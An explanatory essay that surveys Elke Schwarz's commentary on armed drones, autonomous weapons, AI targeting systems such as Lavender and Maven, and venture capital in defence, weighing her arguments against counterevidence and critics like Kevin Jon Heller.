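# Elke Schwarz's public commentary, interviews and talks on military AI

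## Who is Elke Schwarz, and how did the public argument begin with drones?

Elke Schwarz is Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and works on the ethics of war and military technology. Her Queen Mary staff profile, *Professor Elke Schwarz*, lists a business degree from Belmont University in the United States, a master's from the War Studies Department at King's College London and a doctorate from the London School of Economics. Her book *Death Machines: The Ethics of Violent Technologies* came out in 2018. She is Vice-Chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts who press for limits on autonomous weapons. In 2026/27 she holds a fellowship from the British Academy and the German foreign-policy institute DGAP, according to Tech Policy Press' *Elke Schwarz*.

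Schwarz worries that weapons which make killing easier and safer for one side also change how that side thinks about killing. She has raised much the same worry with people outside her field since the mid-2010s, first about armed drones and later about autonomous weapons and AI.

An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons and is flown remotely by a person. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. The same aircraft can be either, depending on whether a person or its software selects the target. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 in which the drones flew entirely beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters. One strayed off course near a petrol station and killed three people who were running for shelter.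 Moffett calls this the first reported use of autonomous weapons against civilians, though the civilians were not the target.

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to people, who formally decide. Lavender and Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, are examples. In *Elke Schwartz*, an interview with Whittaker for the magazine *TANK*, Schwarz carefully distinguished them from autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all of these weapons. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to call off an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Commanders judge whether the harm would be excessive separately for each attack, and the law does not limit how many lawful attacks a state may make.

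### Where the argument reached the public

Schwarz has written for general readers, with an essay on autonomous weapons in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (14 October 2019) and pieces for *The Conversation* on Israel's AI targeting (12 April 2024) and on venture capitalists in the defence industry (16 January 2025). Lawyers and humanitarian officials are more likely to read her work on specialist blogs. In August 2018 the International Committee of the Red Cross published her piece on meaningful human control, the standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to direct or stop a use of force. *Opinio Juris* published her piece on AI targeting in December 2023, and in October 2024 *Just Security* published a defence of ethics alongside law that she wrote with Neil Renic. Queen Mary University of London keeps a dated list of such pieces, which includes no radio or television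 interviews.

Schwarz has also written two longer, more recent essays. In *On the new demise of ethics*, for a Nuffield Foundation collection, Schwarz (2025) says that ethics "has taken a leave of absence" from militaries steeped in AI. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, published in Ethics & International Affairs on 28 September 2026, she asks whether present conduct is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

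The spoken record is larger and harder to use. Schwarz has appeared on the Carnegie Council podcast *Values & Interests*, which comes with a transcript, on the European International Studies Association's *What is...the Role of Automation in War?*, and on Age of AI's *Military AI and the Rise of Apocalyptic Narratives with Elke Schwarz*. She has also given evidence to the House of Lords. She has often spoken to campaigners and secular societies. Drone Wars UK's *Drone Warfare* (2020) invited campaigners to a webinar on 27 October 2020, and Gaffney's *Celebrating ten years of Drone Wars UK* reports that 170 people took part. She spoke to a humanist group in Bromley in April 2022. In November 2024 she sat on a panel at Disruption Network Lab's *Investigating the Kill Cloud* (2024), a Berlin conference of whistleblowers, artists and researchers, and in February 2025 she spoke at Drone Wars UK's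 *Drone Wars online day conference* (2025).

Some of this commentary cannot be quoted. Drone Wars UK's 2020 webinar *Drone Warfare* and the Berlin panel exist as videos without transcripts. The best written record of the webinar is a paraphrase by Gaffney, a vice-president of the peace group Pax Christi. Drone Wars UK's director sits on Pax Christi's board. The source for the Bromley talk is a listener's review.

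Most of these listeners probably already had doubts about military technology, but not all of her audiences are like that. Schwarz told Whittaker that she often speaks to people with military backgrounds, and that the question of whether ethics are a luxury now comes up more than at any time in her career. In autumn 2026 Swedish Defence University's *Who decides?* (2026) paired her with Keith Dear, as two people who had thought about algorithms and force "from opposite directions".

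### From distance to the "ethical weapon"

The argument about drones starts from the danger that air war used to pose to aircrew. Gresham College's *How Are Drones Changing Warfare?* (2020), a public lecture, gives a death rate of 20 per cent for fighter pilots in the Battle of Britain and of over 50 per cent for the aircrew of Bomber Command. A drone crew on the ground faces nothing comparable. Schwarz accepts that this is a real gain for the crew, but she objected in Computer Weekly's *AI interview* in 2023 that "with distance comes risk-lessness for one party" and that the people underneath are no safer unless the attacker uses the weapon in a very pinpointed way, which she said "never happens in warfare". That last claim is too strong, since some strikes plainly do hit only the person the crew aimed at. Her objection depends only on the weaker claim that safety for the attacker does not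 by itself make anyone else safer.

She then turns to the decision to use force. A government that must risk its pilots' lives has a reason to hesitate, even if it has no concern for foreigners, because it will have to explain any pilots' deaths. Drones remove that reason without weakening the reasons for striking. Her argument rests mainly on this lower threshold for using force. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that a drone may allow "a slightly more precise strike", but that civilians will suffer "if you are more inclined to use violence than before".

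Drones can also lead to the same result by changing the habits of the people who use them. According to South East London Humanists' *Killer Robots* (2022), Schwarz said in the Bromley talk that what a technology does *to* us matters more than what it does *for* us, and gave teenagers and their phones as an example. On this view, a drone changes which responses come to mind first, as well as removing a drawback from the calculation. The effect on the calculation is easier to test, because one can at least count strikes.

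In the last step, people begin to describe the weapon itself as ethical. Schwarz dates this idea to the Obama administration's heavy use of drones. Defenders of that policy said that remote strikes would spare civilians and that protecting one's own soldiers was a moral imperative. She told Computer Weekly that the result was a "quasi-moral discourse about a weapon", and that advocates of autonomous weapons now reuse this reasoning.

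Schwarz (2015) had already made this argument for academic readers in *Prescription drones*, which argues that talk of drones borrows from medicine. Officials present a strike as surgery on a diseased body politic, terrorism as the cancer, and the drone as what the expert prescribes. On her account, this makes the ethics of killing a technical matter for specialists, like surgical technique, and removes it from public dispute. *Death Machines* broadened the argument, and Schwarz presented the book to a paying audience on 8 December 2019 at Conway Hall in London, the home of an ethical society. Conway Hall's *Death Machines* (2019) summarises the talk as arguing that military technology is advancing rapidly while the ethical debate has stalled, because the debate has absorbed biological and technological ways of thinking that limit the questions it can raise. For example, someone who asks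 only whether a strike was accurate is no longer asking whether it should have happened. Gaffney reports her saying in the October 2020 webinar that drones and automated weapons are allied developments, that speed, range and reach drive military planning, and that planners can come to see ethics as a hindrance.

Schwarz's complaint is that praise for drones draws attention away from questions about the war. A defender of drones could answer that "ethical weapon" is only shorthand for a weapon that lets its users behave better than they otherwise would. Schwarz partly agrees, since she told Computer Weekly that the issue is how people use drones and what for, but this answer doesn't address her complaint about attention.

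Schwarz took up one of those questions, whether the killing achieves anything, in "Pursuing peace: the strategic limits of drone warfare", a short contribution to *An INS Special Forum* (2017), by Johnson, Dorn and colleagues, in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*. In her notes she cites databases of drone strikes and of terrorist attacks, and Hannah Arendt's *On Violence*, which argues that violence can destroy power but cannot create it. Applied to drones, Arendt's argument explains the limit in the title, since a missile can remove a militant commander but leaves the politics that produced him unsettled. Six years later Schwarz told Computer Weekly that war is a "socio-political problem" which more technology will not solve, and that the long wars of the Western powers are evidence against the promise that advanced weapons end wars sooner.

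### The case for drones

President Obama defended the strikes in a speech at Fort McNair in Washington on 23 May 2013. The peace activist Medea Benjamin interrupted him, and military police and the Secret Service removed her, according to the Quincy Institute's *How the U.S. Created a World of Endless War* (2021). The official case for the strikes had substance. *An INS Special Forum* (2017), the collection that includes Schwarz's essay, opens with Johnson's description of an aircraft that can hover over a target for days and then strike without endangering a pilot. The strikes had reportedly decimated al-Qaeda's leadership, and government experts considered them important for eliminating terrorist safe havens. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *To Drone or Not to Drone* (2013) quotes a stronger claim by the security scholar Daniel Byman, that "drones have done their job remarkably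 well".

Hovering also matters for civilians, because a crew that can watch a house for days can wait until the children have left, which the pilot of a fast jet short of fuel cannot do. The Cipher Brief credits drone intelligence with focusing force on the intended target and limiting the risk to civilians and friendly troops. Schwarz's argument also leaves a moral objection unanswered. If a mission is justified, a commander who could carry it out without risking a crew needs a reason to risk one, and the hesitation this risk would cause is an odd reason to give the crew.

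### Deaths per strike and number of strikes

The two sides can both be right about the facts they stress, as an example with invented numbers shows. An air force makes 100 strikes a year, which kill two civilians each on average, or 200 in all. It then buys drones, and the average falls to one civilian per strike. But commanders now order 300 strikes a year, so 300 civilians die, 50% more than before.

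Suppose instead that the war was getting worse and the air force would have made 300 strikes that year anyway with the old aircraft. Those strikes would have killed 600 people, so the drones saved 300 lives. The death toll is the same in both stories. They differ only in how many strikes would have taken place without drones, which nobody can observe directly.

The better evidence on precision favours those who defend drones. *The drawbacks of drones*, Walsh's study of Pakistan, notes evidence that drones limit civilian deaths more than other kinds of military force do. Schwarz told Computer Weekly that a decade of drone warfare shows civilian casualties "are not necessarily lessened", which is compatible with this evidence only if she means the total. But the study also gives her strategic argument some support. Strikes encouraged militants to move their operations into cities, so a count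 of the people killed by missiles would miss part of the harm.

Casualty figures also deserve some caution. Ella Knight, formerly of Amnesty International, said on the 2020 webinar that the US government took almost two years to admit that its strikes in Somalia had killed and injured civilians. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate on the subject, says that a drone is only as accurate as the human intelligence behind it. If that intelligence is wrong, a missile can land exactly where the crew sent it and still kill the wrong people.

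Available counts support Schwarz's point about the frequency of strikes. The Foreign Policy Research Institute counted about 50 drone strikes under George W. Bush and well over 420 under Obama by August 2013, and the Cipher Brief gives an estimate of 563 for Obama's whole presidency. Both men served eight years, so the rise is roughly elevenfold. For civilian deaths from drones to stay level, deaths per strike would have had to fall by about 91 per cent. Bruntstetter (2012), in *Drones*, put the increase lower, at more than three times as many strikes a year. At exactly three times, the required fall would be two thirds. Such counts vary with the countries and years they cover.

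But more drone strikes don't necessarily mean more air strikes overall. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and Shadow Wars* points out that at crucial moments in Afghanistan, conventional aircraft carried out 90 per cent of the strikes, often with drones supplying the pictures. In such a war, a drone strike may well replace a bombing run. It is harder to say what drone strikes replaced in Pakistan, where the CIA launched hundreds of them and the realistic alternative was often a raid or nothing. Schwarz's case is stronger for Pakistan than for Afghanistan, one of the two countries Computer Weekly names in reporting her view.

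The Foreign Policy Research Institute links the rise in strikes to a larger fleet and better intelligence on a scattered insurgency. Either could produce more strikes even if leaders were no more willing to kill, so the rise does not by itself prove that they were. Researchers at the MIT Center for International Studies identified 18 countries that acquired armed drones between 2001 and 2019, but only 11 that carried out drone strikes in those years, so at least seven governments had armed drones and did not use them for strikes. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Cutting Clean* (2025), the Biden administration tried to limit drone warfare, and Donald Trump's second administration set out to expand it, with an emphasis on cheap attack drones.

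All this suggests that drones tempt governments to use force, but that governments can resist. That claim is more modest than some of Schwarz's, and more useful. *The Tragedy Trap* (Pelopidas and Renic, 2024) argues that treating the harms of drone violence as tragic dilemmas makes foreseeable, solvable problems seem inevitable and excuses people who could have acted otherwise. Critics who say that the drone lowers the threshold for using force risk excusing people in the same way, because somebody still has to order the strike.

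## Can people stay in control of autonomous weapons and AI targeting?

The crew of an armed drone still decide when to fire. In 2018 Schwarz turned to weapons whose software makes that decision, and later to software that leaves the decision to people but does most of the preparation for it. She doubts that people can keep real control of either.

### What control requires

Schwarz gave her reasons in *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an essay for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). States had not agreed on what meaningful human control involves, but the ICRC and Article 36, a British campaign group, had proposed conditions for it. A weapon should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about it, understand that information in context and be able to intervene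 in time, and someone should be accountable for the result. Schwarz accepts these conditions but thinks people may be unable to meet them.

One obstacle to human control is the way people reason when they use computers. Drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Schwarz distinguishes slow, deliberative reasoning from the automatic reasoning people use for routine tasks. When people reason automatically, they play down doubt, fit fragments into a familiar story and ignore missing evidence. They tend to reason this way with computers, and studies have found that they often accept a computer's answer without looking for information that contradicts it, a tendency known as automation bias. Training could help, but only if users can understand well how the system works and when it fails.

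AI makes that picture hard to form. The software can use only what someone has turned into data, and Schwarz notes that labels work well for a chair or a cat but less well for friendship, enmity or identity. Whether an armed man is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep depends on things that are hard to label in this way. Even the programmers may not be able to follow the calculation. She recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes and the root cause took years to find.

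Speed makes checking even harder. Phalanx and SeaRAM, which defend ships against incoming missiles, detect, assess and respond within seconds. More time alone would not restore control, because a user who cannot follow the calculation has little to check. Transparency alone would not restore it either if the weapon acted before anyone could read the explanation.

But a captain who switches on Phalanx in the open sea knows roughly what it will shoot at, and has exercised control in advance by choosing the place, the time and the type of target. That is much harder with a weapon that searches a city for hours, so Schwarz's argument is stronger there. She accepts that meaningful human control can be a useful legal standard, but is "doubtful" that it preserves moral agency, the capacity to weigh a killing and answer for it.

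In the same week, Schwarz read out a statement on behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control at UN talks. The statement, ICRAC (2018), welcomed states' move away from broad terms such as "in-the-loop". Such terms describe where a person is in the process but not what that person can do there.

In an essay for the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Schwarz stressed that the problem was already real. She wrote, in a passage that appears in Queen Mary University of London's *Should killer robots be banned?*, that the US, the UK, China and Russia "already own, or are developing" systems with "intelligent autonomy". That wording covers both weapons in service and research projects, so it gives little idea of how near the danger was. In *AI and Machine Learning Symposium*, an essay for *Opinio Juris*, Schwarz (2020) pointed out that AI is not really an emerging technology, since the field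 goes back to Norbert Wiener and Alan Turing. In the subtitle, she asks whether "humanity-centric AI" for armed conflict is a contradiction in terms. Her answer would probably be close to yes, since she warned in the 2018 essay that moral agency "inevitably atrophies" within the cost-calculating logic of machines.

### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The reported Russian attack of 6 July 2026 tests these worries. Moffett names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The drones were meant to hit fuel canisters, the kind of fixed category that Schwarz thought machines could handle fairly well. But whether a canister is a lawful target depends on who is using the fuel, and these canisters stood near a petrol station. Moffett argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime. The operators also could not intervene when one drone strayed.

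Cases like this raise the fear of a responsibility gap, in which a machine contributes to a wrongful killing and no person can fairly be held responsible. The gap looks small here, because somebody chose fuel canisters as targets and somebody sent drones into a city with no way to recall them. An error of this kind was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the exact one. This fits Schwarz's statement in Ethics & International Affairs that "responsibility in warfare remains a human affair". Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each do a small, reasonable-looking part of the work, as they do in AI targeting.

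### From weapons to target lists

The 2018 essay mentioned in passing that automation bias also affects systems in which a person reviews the machine's choices. The war in Gaza made that point central. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) acknowledge that Gospel, the Israeli system that proposes targets, is not a fully autonomous weapon, since operators, lawyers and others decide whether to strike. They describe the comfort some people take from this human involvement as "misplaced".

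Renic and Schwarz argue that operators are unlikely to know what data the system has, how its makers measured success or how frequent updates change its accuracy. Under time pressure, operators also tend to prefer acting to not acting. Israel favoured Gospel because it produced targets far faster than before, and they conclude that "target expansion, not refinement" is both the purpose and the result.

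The best-known figures on human review come from the Israeli magazine +972. In April 2024 its unnamed intelligence sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person marked by the Lavender system, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and that it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Responsible Statecraft summarises the magazine's reporting as "a few seconds of rubber-stamping". The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It said that its software only helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. If +972's sources are right, that examination was often a formality. But commanders could have required a longer review, so the software alone did not make it so short.

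Schwarz has applied the argument to American operations too. In a 2025 article, she and Renic cite Bloomberg's report that a person working with Project Maven, a US targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each. In March 2026 she told France 24 that human judgement was hard to exercise at the pace of the war on Iran, where US and Israeli forces reportedly hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about 41 an hour. The hourly strike rate is weaker evidence because it does not measure review time. Many teams can work at once, and much of the checking can come earlier. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, US Central Command reviewed targets before the operation began.

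One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. Preliminary investigations found the United States responsible, according to PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026). On the Asymmetrical Haircuts podcast, summarised in Justice Info's *AI on the Battlefield*, Schwarz asked what the strike implies about the drive for faster and larger targeting, given that US forces knew or should have known the building was a school. The Decoder reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. That fits Schwarz's fear of haste, but it does not show that AI chose the target. Hurried staff using paper files could also have missed the note.

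The Pentagon would not say whether AI had played a part, and sometimes the military does not know. *Streamlining the kill chain* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told PBS that recording AI recommendations would be trivial engineering. So militaries could close part of the responsibility gap by keeping records.

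Records would not improve the review itself. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) argues, much as Schwarz does, that some systems reduce the person's role to "nominal input". A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study proposes keeping some targeting cycles slow enough for a person to genuinely evaluate the target. Militaries would then have to give up some of the speed they buy the software for.

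### People as data points

Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 study of collective violence to explain how such work affects the people who do it. Kelman described how people who defer to authority can take part in killing without really making a decision. When the work becomes a routine of repeated steps, moral questions arise less often and people attend to details instead of meaning. Once the victims are dehumanised, the usual restraints on killing no longer seem to apply to them. An officer who works through a queue of machine recommendations may experience all of this at once. The recommendations seem authoritative, working through the queue is routine, and the person to be killed appears as a record that software has assembled from intercepted signals, maps and informants' reports.

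Kelman developed these ideas long before such software existed, so Renic and Schwarz argue by analogy. Researchers could test the claim by giving officers the same targets with and without a machine's recommendation and comparing how many they reject. Besides software, Renic and Schwarz blame hostility after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and a military that had renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting.

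Schwarz draws the deeper version of this argument from two philosophers, Günther Anders and Hannah Arendt. On the Carnegie Council podcast she described a public letter that Anders wrote in 1964 to Klaus Eichmann, whose father Adolf had helped to organise the Holocaust. Anders wanted to know how so many people could take part in extermination that ran almost like a conveyor belt. As Schwarz reads him, they had adapted so fully to a technical world that they performed their functions without feeling responsible for the results. Arendt observed in her work on totalitarianism that people's moral outlook can change, and Schwarz concludes that people must keep practising moral thought. She also borrows a question from Arendt's *The Human Condition*, "What are we doing?", which someone approving eighty targets an hour has little time to ask.

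The comparison with Eichmann needs care because his work served a policy of extermination, whereas targeting software can be used in a lawful campaign or a criminal one. Anders is more helpful for understanding why people inside a technical process may not notice which kind of campaign they are serving.

In the same interview Schwarz said that neither Gaza nor Ukraine offers robust evidence that AI weapons win wars swiftly or strike with great precision. Both wars had dragged on, she said, and the destruction in Gaza was vast. She granted that drones had helped Ukraine hold off a stronger enemy, though mostly because it lacked other weapons. The two wars are evidence against the sweeping promises, but they cannot show how AI affects war in general. A quick end in Ukraine might well have meant a Russian victory, so the war's length is partly a sign that the defence worked. In Gaza, it is hard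 to separate the effect of the software from that of the decision to bomb so heavily.

### The "25 to 50 percent" claim

Schwarz also told France 24 that "some of these large language models have a 25 to 50 percent reliability". She named no model, task or study. The broadcaster's summary applied the range to "AI models" in general.

The closest match to Schwarz's range is a set of figures from Khlaaf. On PBS, about a week after Schwarz's interview, Khlaaf said that the US Air Force had believed one of its targeting models was 90 per cent accurate, when it was only 25 per cent accurate in practice. Khlaaf put Maven's accuracy as low as 30 per cent in some situations, and gave averages as low as 50 per cent. The Air Force example came up in a discussion of vision models, which identify objects such as tanks in images and are not language models. In an undated statement for AI Now, Khlaaf wrote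 that generative AI often achieves "50% accuracy", again without naming a task. Schwarz's range may therefore combine a figure for image recognition with a general one for language models, though she credited nobody. Similar figures also appear elsewhere for different systems. According to Gupta, Khlaaf gave 25 to 30 per cent for Gospel or Lavender "in some cases", but the error rate that +972 reported for Lavender implies an accuracy of about 90 per cent.

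"Reliability" is also ambiguous. Suppose a set of images contains 100 tanks. A system that finds 30 of them and flags nothing else misses most of the tanks but endangers no civilians. Another system finds all 100 but also flags 233 buses, so 30 per cent of its alerts are right. Someone could describe either system as 30 per cent accurate, but the second is far more dangerous to civilians.

Current evidence does not support 25 to 50 per cent as a measure of how well language models perform in targeting. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes a "testing gap": the standard safety tests for these models do not cover military decision support or the law of armed conflict. It is also unclear what the models do. *Testing the Limits* says that forces used them in Iran to identify and prioritise targets. Defense One (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, helps to coordinate other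 software in Maven and does not directly recommend targets. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says that it is unclear exactly how the US used Maven. Khlaaf described a serious error to Democracy Now!, citing an Associated Press investigation in which a model used by the Israeli military misread the Arabic for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. But one case is not enough to calculate an error rate, and general figures for language models go out of date quickly.

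Schwarz would do better without the number, because her argument about control is stronger if the software is usually right. Officers would soon stop trusting a system that was wrong half the time. If it was wrong about one target in 100, an officer approving 80 an hour would encounter an error every 75 minutes on average, after dozens of correct recommendations had made checking seem pointless.

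### Heller's defence of the machine

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller thinks that critics such as Schwarz compare machines with an ideal soldier. In a 2023 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, he argued that real soldiers are prone to overconfidence, stereotyping and many other biases, especially in combat. He wrote that in obeying the law of armed conflict, "humans are the problem, not the solution". He also argued that people would still decide which kinds of target an autonomous weapon attacks, and that soldiers already fire at places where an enemy may be hiding without knowing who is there. Heller added that objecting to these weapons in principle would mean ruling them out even if they killed fewer civilians.

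In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic deny that the case against autonomous weapons depends on soldiers being good. They argue that the law of war was written for flawed human beings and assumes an agent who can understand what killing someone means. A soldier who fires into a wood without seeing anyone still has that understanding. A programmer who specifies a type of target in advance does not decide to kill at the moment of the attack.

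Schwarz and Renic also make a more practical objection: if Heller judges soldiers by their record, he should judge machines the same way. Some of his evidence came from companies' claims about their own products. One firm claimed 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. Another, in a promotional video, claimed nearly 95 per cent for a concealed-weapons scanner meant for shopping malls and hotels. Neither result is strong evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield with smoke, camouflage and an enemy trying to fool the sensor. Schwarz and Renic are right that Heller cannot simply assume machines are superior.

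Schwarz and Renic do less well with Heller's hypothetical. If tests one day showed that an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same battles, an objection in principle would still forbid it, even though more civilians would die without it. They answer mainly that such a weapon is speculative and that "war can always get worse". That is a good reason for caution now, but it does not settle what to do if the evidence changes. Their example of 80 approvals an hour also comes from a system with a person in the loop, so it documents a failure of human review, which is what Heller would expect. The example is still relevant because militaries could modify such systems to work without that person. *Countering the humans vs AWS narrative and the inevitable accountability gaps* (2025), another reply to Heller, makes this point.

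### Is "AI" too vague a target?

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) want writers to name particular systems, because a fault in one kind of military AI may not exist in another. In a footnote they list "Schwarz (2020)", the *Opinio Juris* essay on humanity-centric AI, among works that use "AI" in "a diffuse and imprecise way". In the essay's subtitle, Schwarz does ask a single question about every use of AI in armed conflict.

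The charge is only partly fair to her public commentary as a whole. Schwarz separated Lavender and Gospel from autonomous weapons in her *TANK* interview. On France 24 she distinguished large language models from object-recognition systems and from narrow tools for logistics or translation. Minutes later, though, she gave the reliability figure that blurred those distinctions again. The 2018 essay discusses facial recognition, share trading and a Go-playing program before reaching a conclusion about weapons.

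How much this matters depends on the claim. Automation bias and lack of time can affect the person at the screen whether the recommendation comes from a language model or a much older program. Error rates and opacity vary between systems, so the error rate of a program that detects tanks in photographs cannot show how often a language model will misread an intercepted message.

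## How do technology companies and investors change war, according to Schwarz?

Private companies make much of the targeting software and many of the drones that worry Schwarz, and since about 2018 she has studied what those companies and their investors want. She told the Carnegie Council in August 2025 that she first noticed people in the military talking about agility, iteration and scale, words she associated with software firms. She wanted to know who profits when armies think this way.

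One of Schwarz's early examples was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. In 2023 she told Computer Weekly that she had followed his advocacy for at least five years, and called him "a driving force" behind the idea that the US military and its allies must be ready for AI to keep up with Russia and China. She said that people like Schmidt present themselves as the experts on these systems and sideline the pitfalls, but that the problem was bigger than him.

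Schmidt had influence as chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a Brennan Center study, reports that more than 100 of the commission's recommendations became law in 2021. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), critics objected that he was investing in AI start-ups through his own firm while he chaired the commission. That is a conflict of interest, but it does not show that there was anything wrong with his advice, which both parties in Congress supported.

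### How a venture fund makes money

Schwarz later paid more attention to how such investors earn their money. Venture capital funds invest in many risky young companies, hoping that a few will grow enough to pay for the rest. In *Unicorns for Uniforms*, an essay for *Opinio Juris*, Schwarz (2024) explains that a fund's managers raise money from pension funds, endowments, insurers and rich individuals, and typically have ten years to make it grow. They take 2 to 3 per cent of the portfolio's value each year, and keep 20 to 25 per cent of the gain when they sell a successful company. As many as 90 per cent of start-ups fail.

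If a fund makes ten investments of $10 million each and nine fail completely, it profits only if the tenth returns more than $100 million, over ten times what the fund paid for it. Fees raise that figure. If the managers charge 2 per cent of the original $100 million every year for ten years, investors pay another $20 million, and the managers also keep a fifth of the gain. The fund would then have to sell its stake in the tenth company for about $270 million to double the investors' money, which is a return of only about 7 per cent a year.

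A company that only triples in value is little help to such a fund, so every company in the portfolio has to aim to become enormous. Each must also raise new money every 12 to 18 months, ideally at a higher valuation, which depends largely on what investors expect of the company. Schwarz argues that this discourages prudence and rewards big promises. She gave Theranos as the worst case in a January 2025 article for *The Conversation*, which Asia Times republished. Investors valued the blood-testing company at $10 billion before it emerged that its device did not work as the company claimed, and promises about future wars are even harder to check.

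Defence is an awkward market for these companies because a government can take years to sign a contract. A fund that has to show results within ten years therefore has a reason to change how governments buy. In *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), the research article behind her popular pieces, Schwarz describes venture capital as a powerful new actor in the military domain. The Bulletin cites figures from the data company PitchBook showing that venture investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025.

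### Testing in live wars

Developers improve software by releasing it, watching where it fails and releasing it again. Weapons developers learn most by doing this in a war, because no test range fully reproduces an enemy trying to jam the signal. *Silicon Valley's bet on a future of AI-enabled warfare* (Mariwany and Ware, 2025), a podcast episode with Schwarz, describes war zones from Gaza to Ukraine as testing grounds. Schwarz told the Carnegie Council that the industry needs live conflicts to test and improve its products, and that this creates a set of businesses that "actually depends on conflict".

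In *Tech, Venture Capital and the Hype of War*, Schwarz (2026) gives examples from Ukraine. An initiative called Darkstar connects weapons companies with front-line brigades so that start-ups can test their products in battle, which raises the companies' valuations. Through another scheme, Brave1, soldiers earn points for what they destroy and exchange the points for weapons. A tank is worth 40 points and a dead Russian soldier about 12.

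Schwarz fears that companies will send flawed products to the front and fix them later, harming soldiers and civilians. This has happened to some extent in Ukraine, where Toh and Ayoub report that autonomous drones from American start-ups proved error-prone, hard to repair and easy to jam. Soldiers had to discover these faults during the war, though the Ukrainians made only limited use of the drones.

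The case for the start-ups is also strongest in Ukraine. *The Defence Investment Plan*, published by the UK Ministry of Defence on 30 June 2026, draws the lesson that "cheap, massed, precise systems now dominate" and that speed is decisive. A country under attack cannot wait years for a perfect drone, and it needs a manufacturer who can quickly change the design when the enemy learns to jam one model. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the autonomous-weapons company Anduril and a partner in the venture firm Founders Fund, argues more broadly that responsible investment in defence technology is "critical to our ability to deter unnecessary wars".

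Schwarz grants that drones have helped Ukraine, and she wrote in the 2026 essay that those fighting know their survival depends on a continued supply of weapons and the finance behind it. Her remaining objection is that the soldiers who test a company's products risk their lives, while its investors risk their money if the war goes badly for the company. But a Ukrainian brigade may well think that investors' profits matter little if the drones work.

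Schwarz identifies an incentive to prolong wars, but she doesn't show that investors make wars last longer. She offers no case of someone acting on that incentive, such as investors lobbying against a ceasefire or a government fighting on to protect its suppliers. The war in Ukraine has continued because Russia has kept attacking.

The incentive is also weaker than she suggests, because a weapons company can profit greatly from the fear of war. Shipyards have earned money from nuclear-armed submarines for decades without any of the submarines firing a missile in combat. Companies that want battlefield data need some war somewhere, but they don't need it to continue once they have the data. For steady sales, they need governments that expect to fight. This supports a narrower worry, that companies and their investors will exaggerate threats.

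### What armies buy

There is much better evidence that companies and investors influence what armies buy. In the article that Asia Times republished, Schwarz cites Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, who said that the company at first spent more on "lawyers and lobbyists than engineers". SpaceX and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, both sued the US government for the chance to compete for contracts. Former officials have also joined the industry, including Mike Gallagher, a Republican congressman until 2024, who became Palantir's head of defence that August. At one congressional hearing, all five start-ups that testified had ties to the same venture firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

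People also move from technology companies into government and the military. Michael Obadal, formerly a senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the US Army in September 2025, though he promised to stay out of most decisions that affect the company's interests. The Army has also made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar.

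The rules have also changed in the way these companies wanted. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes the rise of "other transaction" agreements, which let the Pentagon buy without following its standard contracting rules. The Pentagon made about 1,700 such awards in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024, the latter worth $18 billion. Schmidt, Sankar and Andreessen Horowitz had all recommended these agreements, and in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way to buy software. Schwarz argues that faster buying weakens oversight, and the evidence supports her on this point. In September 2025, Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon still lacked reliable data on these agreements.

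It is less clear how much of the change investors caused. Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, complained about burdensome purchasing rules on 10 September 2001. One of his successors, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University in 2015 to win back Silicon Valley. Officials wanted faster buying long before the recent surge in venture money, so the lobbying probably sped up a change many of them already favoured.

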